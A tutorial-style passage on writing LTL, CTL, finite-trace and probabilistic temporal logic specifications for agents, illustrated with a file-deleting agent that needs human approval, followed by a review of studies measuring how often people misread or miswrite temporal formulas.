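# Writing correct temporal and probabilistic logic specifications for agent behavior

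## What does a temporal formula say about an agent?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how the facts about a system change over time. It can express that a human approved a deletion before the file was gone, whereas propositional logic can express only that the human has approved the deletion and the file is gone. Computer scientists use temporal logic to write specifications, which are exact statements of what a program must and must not do. Other programs can then check a mathematical model of the system against these specifications. Temporal logic descends from tense logic, which the philosopher Arthur Prior developed. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) adapted a tense logic to computing and proposed temporal reasoning as a single approach to verifying sequential and parallel programs.

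An agent is a program or robot that acts repeatedly in some environment, with each action depending on what has happened so far. Given a temporal formula, a model checker searches a model of the agent for runs that violate it. Probabilistic logics add a bound on how likely a run is to satisfy the formula, and tools such as PRISM and Storm calculate that probability. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions while an agent learns, is also built from a formula. All of these tools follow the formula exactly as written. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues point out in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* that a tool that builds a system from a specification will produce what the formula describes, whether or not the writer wanted it. The writer therefore has to know exactly which runs a formula allows.

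### States, propositions and traces

Take a software agent that tidies a shared folder and may delete files when a human lets it. A state is a snapshot of this agent at one moment. The real program's state includes the contents of every file and a great deal else, but a specification needs only a few yes-or-no facts about it, the atomic propositions. Two will do for now:

- ok: a human approves now.
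- del: the agent deletes a file now.

The word "now" means that the proposition ok is true in the state where an approval arrives and false in the next one, unless the human approves again. It marks an event rather than a standing permission, and nearly everything below would need different formulas if ok meant "an approval is in force". Neither proposition specifies a file, so the record is the same whether the agent deletes the file the human approved or a different one. Separate propositions for each file would fix that but make the formulas longer.

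One run of the agent is a trace: a sequence of states, each shown as the set of propositions true in it. The trace

{ } {ok} {del} { } { } …

describes a run in which nothing relevant happens at first, then a human approves, then the agent deletes one file, and after that neither event ever occurs again. Positions count from 0, so the approval sits at position 1.

### The operators of LTL

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single infinite trace. Formulas combine atomic propositions using "not", "and", "or", the arrow → ("if … then"), and temporal operators. In the definitions below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas and i for any position in the trace.

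| Formula | Reading | Holds at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds at position i + 1 |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at some position j ≥ i |
| G φ | always | φ holds at every position j ≥ i |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds at i, or G φ holds at i |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0, so the bare formula del describes only the first state. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent definition that some readers find easier to work with, based on dropping states from the start of the trace. X φ holds if φ holds on what remains after the first state is dropped. G φ holds if φ holds on what remains however many states are dropped, including zero. In temporal logic, "eventually" and "always" both include the present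 moment, which everyday English leaves open.

Operators can be nested, and their order changes the meaning. GF ok requires an approval at or after every position, so ok is true infinitely often. FG ok requires a position from which ok is true in every state. A trace that alternates between {ok} and { } forever satisfies GF ok but violates FG ok.

The difference between U and W comes down to traces in which the awaited event never arrives. Both operators obey the same one-step law, which Katoen (2019), in *Model Checking*, gives for "until" as

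φ U ψ = ψ or (φ and X(φ U ψ)).

"φ until ψ" and "φ weak until ψ" obey the same law, which makes the formula true at a state exactly when ψ holds there, or when φ holds there and the formula is true at the next state. The formula is therefore true if ψ holds now and false if neither φ nor ψ does. If only φ holds, the same check has to be repeated at the next state. On a trace where φ always holds and ψ never does, the check never ends, and the law is consistent with either verdict. "Until" is the smallest solution of the law and is false on such a trace, while "weak until" is the largest and is true.

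### Two rules about deletion

A first rule for the agent is that no deletion happens before an approval:

(not del) W ok

The first-approval rule forbids any deletion before the first state with an approval. If no approval ever comes, it forbids deletion for the entire run. The rule needs the weak until operator (W) because a human is free never to approve. With strong until (U), the formula would also require that an approval eventually arrive, so an agent that behaved perfectly would fail it if its human never approved.

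The definition places no condition on del at the position j where ok holds, so a state {ok, del}, with approval and deletion at the same instant, satisfies the rule. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much time a state covers in the model. If one state covers a minute of activity, the deletion could have come before the approval. A writer who needs a strictly earlier approval can use (not del) W (ok and not del).

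The first-approval rule has a larger gap: after the first approval it places no further condition on anything. One click would license any number of deletions. To require a fresh approval for each deletion, add a clause that starts the same demand over again after every deletion:

((not del) W ok) and G(del → X((not del) W ok))

This is the fresh-approval rule. The part under G applies at every position. If the agent deletes there, then from the next state onwards it must not delete again until an approval arrives. Without the X, (not del) W ok would have to hold in the same state as the deletion, which is possible only if an approval also occurs in that state. The opening clause is needed because the part under G restricts the agent only after a deletion, so on its own it would allow the first deletion without approval.

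The following traces all end in empty states forever.

| Trace | (not del) U ok | First-approval rule | Fresh-approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } { } { } … | false | true | true |
| { } {ok} {del} { } … | true | true | true |
| { } {del} {ok} { } … | false | false | false |
| { } {ok} {del} {del} { } … | true | true | false |
| {ok} {ok} {del} {del} { } … | true | true | false |
| {ok, del} { } { } … | true | true | true |

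The fresh-approval rule rejects the trace with two approvals followed by two deletions. Approvals do not accumulate under this rule, so the second click changes nothing and the first deletion uses up both. Someone might prefer the rule that deletions never outnumber approvals. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, discuss a property of this form, for a vending machine that must never have dispensed more drinks than it has received coins. The property defines a precise set of traces, but no LTL formula expresses it, because checking it requires a counter that can grow without limit.

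Checking the fresh-approval rule takes almost no memory. A monitor for it has two conditions, locked and unlocked, and starts locked. An approval without a deletion unlocks it. Any deletion locks it again, even one in the same state as an approval. A deletion without an approval breaks the rule if the monitor is locked when it occurs.

### Safety and liveness

The fresh-approval rule is a safety property because there is such a moment. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Baier and Katoen define it using bad prefixes. A bad prefix of a property is a finite beginning of a trace that has no infinite continuation satisfying the property, and a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix. The shortest bad prefixes for the first-approval rule consist of any number of empty states, possibly none, followed by {del}.

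The simplest safety properties are invariants, such as G(not del), which require one condition to hold in every state. The first-approval rule is not an invariant, because whether a state containing del violates it depends on what came before. Baier and Katoen illustrate this with a cash dispenser that must pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN.

No finite part of a trace can violate a liveness property. F ok is a liveness property because an approval may still come, however long the agent has waited. So is G(del → F ok), which requires that some approval accompany or follow every deletion. No log of the agent's behaviour could prove a breach of this formula, though it may look like a sensible rule for after-the-fact review. Requiring the approval within 100 steps of the deletion makes it a safety property, because any breach is then evident by the hundredth step.

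*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines liveness in terms of finite beginnings and proves that every property, meaning any set of infinite traces, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. It gives "until" as an example of a formula that is neither safety nor liveness. For the agent, (not del) U ok splits into the first-approval rule, which is safety, and F ok, which is liveness.

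The split matters in practice because an idle agent satisfies every rule that only forbids actions. An agent that never touches a file, for example, satisfies both deletion rules. If the agent is supposed to be useful, the specification also has to contain a formula that requires some work. The newsletter Computer Things remarks that a system satisfies all safety properties if it sits there and does nothing. That is slightly too strong, because "the agent acts in the next state" is also a safety property by the definition above, and an idle agent violates it.

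### From one trace to all of them

An agent has many possible runs, and a transition system describes them together. It is a list of states, each with its propositions and its possible successors, plus one or more initial states. Here is a simple one for the file agent, which starts in wait:

| State | Propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| wait | { } | wait, approved |
| approved | {ok} | delete |
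| delete | {del} | wait, delete |

The step from delete to itself represents a retry: the file system reports an error and the agent tries again without asking.

A system satisfies an LTL formula when all of its traces do. The system above fails F del because the agent can stay in wait forever, and it also fails not F del because other runs do reach a deletion. Exactly one of φ and not φ is true of a single trace, but a system fails both whenever some of its runs satisfy φ and others do not. Katoen's lecture *Linear temporal logic* gives a minimal example, a start state with one branch that leads to the event and another that never does. When a checker rejects a formula, that therefore doesn't show that the system satisfies its negation.

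The writer often does not care about the run in which the system waits forever, and can exclude it with an assumption. The formula (GF ok) → (F del) requires a deletion only in runs where the human keeps approving. The system satisfies this formula because every approval leads to a deletion.

Leslie Lamport described the underlying confusion in a note on his paper *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*. In Pnueli's logic, something is "not always" true if it eventually becomes false, as in "it doesn't always rain." Lamport observed that when most computer scientists said a program does not always give the right answer, they meant that it might give a wrong one. Expressing what might happen requires a logic that allows more than one possible future.

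### Possible futures: CTL

Computation tree logic, or CTL, is such a logic. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced it in 1981. Its formulas are true or false of a state, and they use two path quantifiers. A means "on all paths from this state", and E means "on some path from this state". In CTL every temporal operator stands directly behind a quantifier, which gives pairs such as these:

- EF del: the agent can reach a deletion.
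- AF ok: an approval is inevitable.
- AG(not del): no reachable state contains a deletion.
- EG(not ok): some run never gets an approval.

In any one state, a CTL formula or its negation holds. The negation of AF del is EG(not del), "some run never deletes", and no longer a claim about all runs. (A system with several initial states can still fail both, if the states disagree.)

A typical use is recoverability. Let reset be true when the agent is back in a clean starting configuration. Then AG EF reset requires that from every reachable state some path leads to a reset. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, presents the same pattern as the way to express that a return to the start is always possible. No LTL formula is equivalent to it, and the proof needs only two tiny systems:

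| System | State | Propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recovery | work | { } | work, clean |
| | clean | {reset} | work |
| Without recovery | work | { } | work |

Both systems start in work. The system with recovery satisfies AG EF reset, because its agent can always move to clean in one step. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF reset. Then every trace of this system would satisfy φ, including the one in which the agent stays in work forever. That is the only trace of the system without recovery, so that system would satisfy φ too. But it violates AG EF reset, since its agent can never get back to a clean state, so φ cannot exist. Baier and Katoen give the argument in this form. It works because removing possible behaviour from a system can never make it violate an LTL formula that it satisfied before. Removing behaviour can make a system violate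 AG EF reset, because that formula requires that a reset be possible, not that one happen. The nearest LTL formula, GF reset, requires that resets keep happening, and even the system with recovery fails it.

Two formulas can look like translations of each other and still differ. Let p mean "no write is in progress". LTL's FG p requires that on each run there comes a point after which the agent never writes again. CTL's AF AG p requires that each run reaches a state from which no write is possible any more. Katoen (2007), in *CTL, LTL and CTL∗*, separates them with three states, here recast for the agent, which starts in idle:

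| State | Propositions | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle | {p} | idle, write |
| write | { } | closed |
| closed | {p} | closed |

Every trace satisfies FG p, because the agent either idles forever, with p true throughout, or writes once and ends up in closed. But the system fails AF AG p. On the run that stays in idle forever, the agent can always move to write at the next step, so no state on that run satisfies AG p. The agent keeps the ability to write even though it never uses it, which matters to someone who wants to hand over a folder with confidence.

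Erasing the quantifiers from AF AG p leaves FG p. By a theorem of Clarke and Draghicescu, which Baier and Katoen cite, a CTL formula either is equivalent to the LTL formula left after erasing its quantifiers or has no LTL equivalent. AG p is equivalent to G p, and AG AF p is equivalent to GF p. FG p, however, is an LTL formula with no CTL equivalent. For every n, Baier and Katoen construct one system that satisfies FG p and another that does not, such that no CTL formula of length up to n distinguishes them. A larger logic, CTL*, removes the restriction on where quantifiers may appear and contains both LTL and CTL.

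Two systems with identical traces can satisfy different CTL formulas. In an example Farzan takes from Baier and Katoen's textbook, one vending machine keeps both soda and beer available after payment and selects one later, while another blocks one of the two buttons as soon as the customer pays. Both machines produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so they satisfy the same LTL formulas over those events. But a CTL formula can require that both drinks still be possible one step after payment, and only the first machine satisfies it. For an agent, the corresponding question is whether a request can still be cancelled after it is submitted.

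### Runs that end

Most software agents finish their task and stop. LTLf interprets LTL formulas over finite traces, with positions 0 to N. "Always" then means at every position up to N, and "eventually" means at some position up to N. The last state has no next position, so X φ is false there for every φ. As a result, not X del is true at the last state but X(not del) is false, even though the two formulas are equivalent in LTL. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next (Xw). Xw φ is true at the last state and has the same truth value as X φ everywhere else.

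This affects the fresh-approval rule directly. Consider the run {ok} {del}, in which the agent gets its approval, deletes the file and stops. It is a model of good conduct. But the rule as written requires X((not del) W ok) at the deletion, there is no next state, and the run fails. On finite traces the correct formula is

((not del) W ok) and G(del → Xw((not del) W ok)).

Nested operators also change meaning on finite traces, where GF p and FG p both mean "p holds in the last state". GF p requires p to hold at or after every position. Nothing comes after the last position, so p must hold there, and if it does, the requirement is met for every earlier position too. FG p requires a position from which p holds to the end. That stretch always includes the last state, and p holding in the last state is enough, because the stretch can start there. Greenman and colleagues use FG green as the LTLf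 formula for "green is on in the final state", a requirement that makes no sense for infinite traces, which have no final state. If a writer takes GF ok from an LTL textbook and applies it to finite logs to require regular human check-ins, a single approval at the end satisfies the formula.

It is possible to stay with LTL and stretch the finite run. Alpern and Schneider do so by repeating the final state forever. For propositions that mark events this is dangerous, because {ok} {del} becomes {ok} {del} {del} {del} … and breaks the fresh-approval rule. Padding with empty states avoids the problem. The alternative is to mark the end with a proposition of its own, and that has a cost in length. Greenman and colleagues illustrate it with a philosopher who, whenever she wants to eat ice cream (w), must eat it (e) before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, the LTLf formula is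 G(w → F e). In LTL the melting needs a proposition m, and the formula becomes

(not m) and F m and G(m → G m) and G(m or (w → F(e and not m))).

The extra clauses establish that the ice cream melts at some point after the start and stays melted. Only the last clause contains the requirement.

Specifications for robots and other physical systems often need to describe real time and measured quantities instead of steps and yes-or-no facts. Signal temporal logic (STL) attaches time intervals to the operators and uses numerical thresholds as its basic statements, so G[0,10](speed < 2) requires a speed below 2 throughout the first ten seconds.

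### Model checking as a search

A system with a loop has infinitely many traces, so nobody can test them one by one. Model checking instead looks for a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies ¬φ. A system fails φ exactly when it has such a trace, and a program can search a finite transition system for one. If an exhaustive search finds none, the system satisfies φ.

For the first-approval rule the negation is, by a law in Katoen's lecture,

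(not del and not ok) U (del and not ok).

This describes the bad prefixes found earlier, in which nothing happens for a while and then an unapproved deletion occurs. For a longer formula, the checker converts the negation into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it if it violates the formula. The checker then runs the automaton in step with the system and explores the pairs of system and automaton states that arise.

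The two-condition monitor for the fresh-approval rule can play this part for the file agent. The search begins in wait with the monitor locked. It moves to approved, and the monitor unlocks. The step to delete locks it again. From delete, one possible next state is delete itself, and this second deletion arrives while the monitor is locked. The checker stops and prints the path it has followed:

wait, approved, delete, delete.

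The search finds the retry, in which the agent deletes again without a new approval. The first-approval rule would have missed it, since every run of this system has an approval before its first deletion. If we remove the step from delete to itself, only three pairs remain reachable: wait with the monitor locked, approved with it unlocked, and delete with it locked. None is a violation, so checking these three pairs shows that none of the system's infinitely many runs contains one.

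Because the fresh-approval rule is a safety property, the checker only had to find one reachable bad state. Baier and Katoen describe the standard algorithm, a depth-first search that keeps its current path on a stack. When the search reaches a bad state, the stack holds a counterexample. For a fixed condition, the running time is proportional to the number of reachable states and transitions. Liveness properties take more work to check because no finite path can violate them. The checker searches for a path into a cycle that the system can repeat forever. The loop from wait back to wait is enough to violate F del.

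A CTL checker works from the inside of the formula outwards, computing for each part the set of states where it holds. To check AG EF reset, it starts with the states where reset holds, then keeps adding states that have a successor in the set until the set stops growing. These are the states that satisfy EF reset. The system satisfies the whole formula if every reachable state is among them.

### Adding probabilities

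So far each step has been either possible or impossible. The file agent fails the fresh-approval rule whether its retry happens once in three attempts or once in a million, but sometimes the user wants to know how often it happens. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Baier, Katoen and Parker name two basic models for such questions.

A Markov chain gives each state fixed probabilities for the next state. In the file agent, the delete state might lead back to the wait state with probability 0.98 and to another deletion with probability 0.02.

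In each state of a Markov decision process (MDP), someone or something chooses an action, and the outcome is then random. The chapter by Baier, de Alfaro and their co-authors also attaches costs to the actions, so one can ask about expected cost as well as probability. After an error, the file agent might choose between retrying and asking the human again, each with a certain probability of success.

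A scheduler is a rule that resolves every such choice, for example "after an error, always ask again". It is also called a policy, strategy or adversary. Given a scheduler, every step of the process has a definite probability.

The operator P turns a probability into a yes-or-no statement. P≥0.95[X(not del)] holds in a state of a Markov chain if the probability that the next state contains no deletion is at least 0.95. With the numbers above, it holds in delete, where this probability is 0.98. In an MDP, the answer could depend on the scheduler, so the formula is usually read as requiring the bound to hold under every scheduler.

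## How often do people get temporal formulas wrong?

Few experiments have measured how accurately people work with temporal formulas. Error rates range from a few percent when experts judge a single trace to about two thirds when beginners write formulas. The results depend heavily on the task, so this section separates reading a formula, writing one, judging whether a trace satisfies one, and deciding whether a whole specification is good enough.

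Greenman and colleagues began the first large study of LTL after a research talk on robot planning. The speaker opened with a short introduction to LTL that contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, many of whom knew some LTL, noticed it.

### Reading, writing and judging traces

Most questions in the 2022 study concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They came in three kinds:

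- Reading: put a formula into English. For red → XXX red, a correct answer is that if the red light is on in the first state, it is also on in the fourth.
- Writing: turn an English sentence into a formula. One sentence was that the red light cannot stay on for three states in a row, for which G not(red and X red and XX red) is correct.
- Judging traces: say whether a given trace satisfies a given formula, yes or no.

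The study had four rounds. In spring 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course at a private US university wrote questions and answered each other's. This round was for finding questions that exposed misunderstandings, and the error rates below exclude it. In 2021, 57 students from the next year's class answered 19 questions each. That summer, 29 researchers with some previous exposure to LTL each answered nine questions picked at random from a similar set. Twenty-two of them worked at least partly in formal methods. In 2022, 11 more students answered 19 questions over a video call and explained their reasoning aloud, so that the interviewer could tell a slip from a real misunderstanding.

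| Group | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing | Wrong when judging traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% | 12% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% | 3% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% | 14% |

The last column counts only the wrong answers that Greenman and colleagues could match to a particular misunderstanding, so the full error rates may be somewhat higher. The questions were also yes-or-no, so someone guessing would get about half of them right.

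In every group, the error rate for writing formulas was about twice the rate for reading them. This is unfortunate, because people have to write a formula before they can use a model checker or build a shield. However, some of the gap may come from the marking. A person who reads "red U green" and answers "red is on until green is on" is marked correct even if they don't know what happens if green never comes on. A written formula doesn't allow this ambiguity, and software checked whether each of the students' formulas was equivalent to the intended answer. The reading scores therefore probably overstate people's understanding.

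The 28% figure for researchers rests on little data. Each researcher wrote two formulas, and about 16 of the 58 were wrong. Even if all 58 were independent, the confidence interval would run from roughly 18% to 40%.

Ambiguous English accounts for some of the students' errors. One prompt said that the blue light "will turn on", which was intended to mean that it is on now or later. Some students wrote a formula that requires the light to be off at first and then come on, which is a fair reading of the words. The 2021 class gave 18 such answers among its 285 formulas, and accepting them would lower its error rate from 47% to about 41%. After Greenman and colleagues reworded the prompts, none of the 11 students in 2022 gave such an answer, but their error rate was still 47%.

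### Finite traces and the experts' symposium

In their 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues tested whether people who know LTL can also reason about finite traces. They collected more than 3,000 answers from five groups. Three groups had seen LTL before and answered questions about both LTL and LTLf: two successive classes of a UK university course on agents that program themselves, and 24 people from a 2023 research symposium on finite-trace logics for AI. The other two groups came from an embedded systems course at a US university and answered questions about LTL only. One had read the textbook but had not yet had a lecture on LTL, and the other answered after the lecture.

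| Group | Respondents | Wrong when reading | Wrong when writing | Wrong when judging traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK class, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% | 2% |
| UK class, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% | 3% |
| Symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| US class, before lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% | 27% |
| US class, after lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% | 20% |

Even the symposium group, who specialize in temporal logic, got about a third of their formulas wrong. Other questions gave an equation that holds in LTL and asked whether it still holds in LTLf. One example was "not X a = X(not a)", which does not hold in LTLf. The symposium group got 21% of these questions wrong, compared with 7% in each UK class.

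Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between groups, so these results don't show that students understand finite traces better than experts do. The groups differed in their preparation and in how they took the survey. The UK students had just had a lecture on LTLf and answered all five writing prompts as homework. Each symposium respondent got two of those five at random. The organisers allowed 15 minutes during the conference and didn't explain the semantics of LTLf first. Ten people finished in that time, eight more finished before the conference ended, and six answered later. Only 11 of the 24 said they knew LTLf in particular.

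The two US surveys differed even more. The one before the lecture had two writing prompts, neither involving "until", and the one after it had five harder prompts. The drop in the error rate from 66% to 63% therefore probably understates how much the students learned. The figures for the 2023 UK class are also inconsistent. The percentage for writing corresponds to 180 formulas, the number that 18 students would produce, but 22 took part.

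The number of wrong formulas also overstates the number of separate mistakes. In the three groups that studied finite traces, participants answered each prompt with one formula in LTL and one in LTLf, and a person with one wrong idea usually repeated it in both. When participants had to specify that red is on exactly once, 24 answers across all groups contained the same error, but they came from 14 people.

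Comparisons within a group are safer, because the same people answered every kind of question. In all five groups, writing had the highest error rate and judging traces had the lowest.

### Judging a whole specification

A person approving a specification must decide whether every run it allows is acceptable, which is harder than checking whether one trace satisfies it. Many papers recommend temporal logic for this on the grounds that people can read it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable or something similar. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

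Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also recruited by email from formal methods groups. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. Winning meant avoiding the red agents, a safety requirement, and reaching a flag and bringing it home, which the study treated as liveness. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because blue could meet it and still lose.

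Each participant judged 30 of 60 specifications. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is above the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers, but below the 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid". More often than not, they were right about valid specifications and wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan, found it and stopped. A safety reviewer who works this way will miss the cases that the review is meant to catch. Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency when they reanalysed the trace judgements from the 2022 LTL study, where people had more trouble with traces that violate a formula than with traces that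 satisfy it.

Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the specification was shown as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the low scores. Participants said they preferred the English. The length of the specification, from 17 to 49 symbols, also had no significant effect on accuracy.

In *STL*, a follow-up that Siu co-authored, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. This is a form of active learning, in which students produce something instead of only reading or listening. The team recruited 55 adults and set four aside to think aloud. The other 51 each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which an agent had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of a stationary opponent. This time participants chose between two answers, valid and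 invalid.

A control group answered "valid" or "invalid" without having to draw any runs. A second group had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". The third group had the same task as the second, but software rejected any run that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
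| Drawing runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. Each group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is limited evidence against active learning because the groups were small. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up, each group had about 15. With scores this spread out, an experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a real gain of five points. The experiment also lasted a single session, whereas much of the research that reports strong benefits from active learning covers a semester or more.

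The rise from 45% to 65% between the two STL experiments does not show that people improved, because the second experiment had two possible answers instead of three, used a different game, and did not include scores from people who gave up.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs people drew did not satisfy the specification, so many people had misunderstood what it allowed. But understanding the specification was not enough to judge its validity correctly. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly called it valid were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it than people who answered correctly. They could find permitted runs that won but overlooked those that lost. This fits the explanation Siu and colleagues gave for their own results. However, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the general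 lean towards "valid" did not reappear.

### Experience and confidence

Experience helps, but it does not make people reliable. The researchers who took part in the 2022 LTL study made far fewer errors than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely within the most familiar group, which had only 13 members. Self-ratings are also a rough measure. Some participants mistook everyday arithmetic for formal logic, so Siu and colleagues lowered their ratings.

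Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, but only seven people in their sample rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5, so the study was unlikely to detect one. Earlier experiments by Rick Vinter on Z, an older specification language that has little in common with LTL, suggest that the kind of experience matters. According to Siu and colleagues, years of work with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, and short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

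Confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Participants in the first STL experiment were more confident when they were correct, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The 13 people who knew formal methods were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, with no significant difference between the two. In the second experiment, confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group. People with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for their wrong answers (0.53) than for their right ones (0.32). An expert's assurance that a formula is correct is therefore weak evidence, and a team needs some other check.

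### Would people do better with real tools?

These experiments used toy systems such as coloured lights, a small locomotive and games on a grid, which could bias the results in either direction. Real specifications are longer, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that complicated formulas hide many more problems. But professionals know the system, have time to reconsider and have a reason to care. The 29 researchers were unpaid and may not have double-checked their answers. Low effort is a less convincing explanation for the STL results, since both experiments paid participants for each correct answer.

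Participants in the LTL surveys also worked without a model checker. The 2021 students were supposed to check only syntax, although their usual tool could also have shown them what their formulas meant. A counterexample from a model checker can reveal a mistake in the formula as well as in the system. Greenman and colleagues point out that this fails when the formula and the system are wrong in the same way. This would happen if the file agent's owner wanted the fresh-approval rule but wrote the first-approval rule, which permits the agent's unapproved retry.

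People did better in two studies of purpose-built interfaces. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, a tool that turns people's descriptions of an agent's behaviour into LTLf queries and shows them matching video clips. Participants with no training in logic succeeded at every task significantly more often than the study's threshold, although some struggled with the constraints. *ViSpec* describes a graphical editor that translates diagrams into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL's operators. Students and people from industry both used it to define requirements with high accuracy.

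Neither result contradicts the LTL surveys, because the users did not write formulas by hand. Mistakes also matter less in a query tool than in a specification, because a user can try again if the clips look wrong. Several ASQ-IT users said they understood the tool only after trial and error. Fixed sentence templates may help too. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 students formalised business rules, and the templates produced more correct results than LTL.

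### What newer data add

The largest recent collection of answers comes from a free online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 people had used it by April 2025 and had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. This is about half the error rate of the students who wrote formulas in 2021, but the tasks differ. The tutor's users choose answers from a list and never write formulas, and the total combines questions about formulas with questions about traces. The tutor also bases its wrong options on known misunderstandings and gives each user more questions on their weak points, which should raise the error rate. The 23% figure therefore cannot show whether people in general have got better at LTL.

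No one seems to have repeated the 2022 survey with a larger group of researchers. In their March 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) still described the evidence as coming from more than 150 students and 29 researchers. They also described a new experiment in which people chose between formulas by sorting traces. Most of the LTL data come from one group of collaborators and a few university courses. Both STL experiments come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the second differed too much from the first to count as a replication.

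There may be no human studies of CTL or PCTL. Greenman and colleagues name CTL as a subject for future work. They expect people to make errors in CTL that they don't make in LTL, and warn that reusing their LTL questions would miss these errors. CTL and PCTL both contain "next", "until" and "eventually", so people who misunderstand these operators in LTL will probably misunderstand them in CTL and PCTL too. It is not known how many further errors CTL's path quantifiers and PCTL's probability bounds cause.

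## Which mistakes do they make, and why?

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from their 2022 study, *Little Tricky Logic*, using eleven labels. Two of the researchers labelled formulas separately, compared results and revised the labels over eight rounds. They agreed almost completely on a final test of 28 formulas. Their 2024 study added six more labels, two of them for finite traces only.

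The table shows the main mistakes. In each row, the trace satisfies one of the two formulas and violates the other. The letters r, g and b mean that the red, green or blue light is on, m means that a robot's motor is on, and a means that the robot is at its destination.

| Mistake | Intended sentence | Wrong formula | Right formula | Separating trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing G | Whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after | r → (X not r and XX r) | G(r → (X not r and XX r)) | { } {r} { } { } … (breaks the sentence) |
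| Missing F | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(r → b) | G(r → F b) | {r} {b} { } … (fits) |
| U taken for W | Red is on until green comes on, which may never happen | r U g | r W g | {r} {r} {r} … (fits) |
| U taken as exclusive | The motor is on until the robot arrives, then off | m U a | m U (a and not m) | {m} {m, a} {m, a} … (breaks) |
| G inside U | Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off for good | (G r) U (G not r) | r U (G not r) | {r} { } { } … (fits) |
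| Wrong step | Red is on in exactly one state | (not r) U (r and G not r) | (not r) U (r and X G not r) | {r} { } { } … (fits) |
| Spreading X | Red is never on for three states in a row | G(not XXX r) | G not(r and X r and XX r) | {r} {r} {r} { } … (breaks) |
| Trace length (LTLf) | Blue is on in the first state, off in the second, and keeps alternating | b and G(b → Xw(not b and Xw b)) | b and X(not b) and G(b → Xw(not b and Xw b)) | {b}, a single state (breaks) |

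Five of these wrong formulas are as participants wrote them, except for changes of colour. The examples for the missing F and the first two mistakes with U are illustrations.

### How each mistake works

A formula with no temporal operator in front is checked only at the first state. If red is off in that state, the formula in the first row is true whatever red does later. In the 2022 study, at least one answer to every writing question lacked a G, either in front of the whole formula or around part of it. People also add a G when they read, and many took r → XXX r to mean that whenever red is on, it is on three states later. Language models leave out operators too. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts 18 missing temporal operators among its models' errors.

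In these examples the missing G makes the rule too lax, while the missing F makes it too strict, because blue then has to be on in the same state as red. When judging traces, some people read an F into a formula that had none, for example by accepting r on a trace where red comes on later. Greenman and colleagues wondered whether these people thought a match could start partway through the trace, but none of the students who reasoned aloud showed signs of this.

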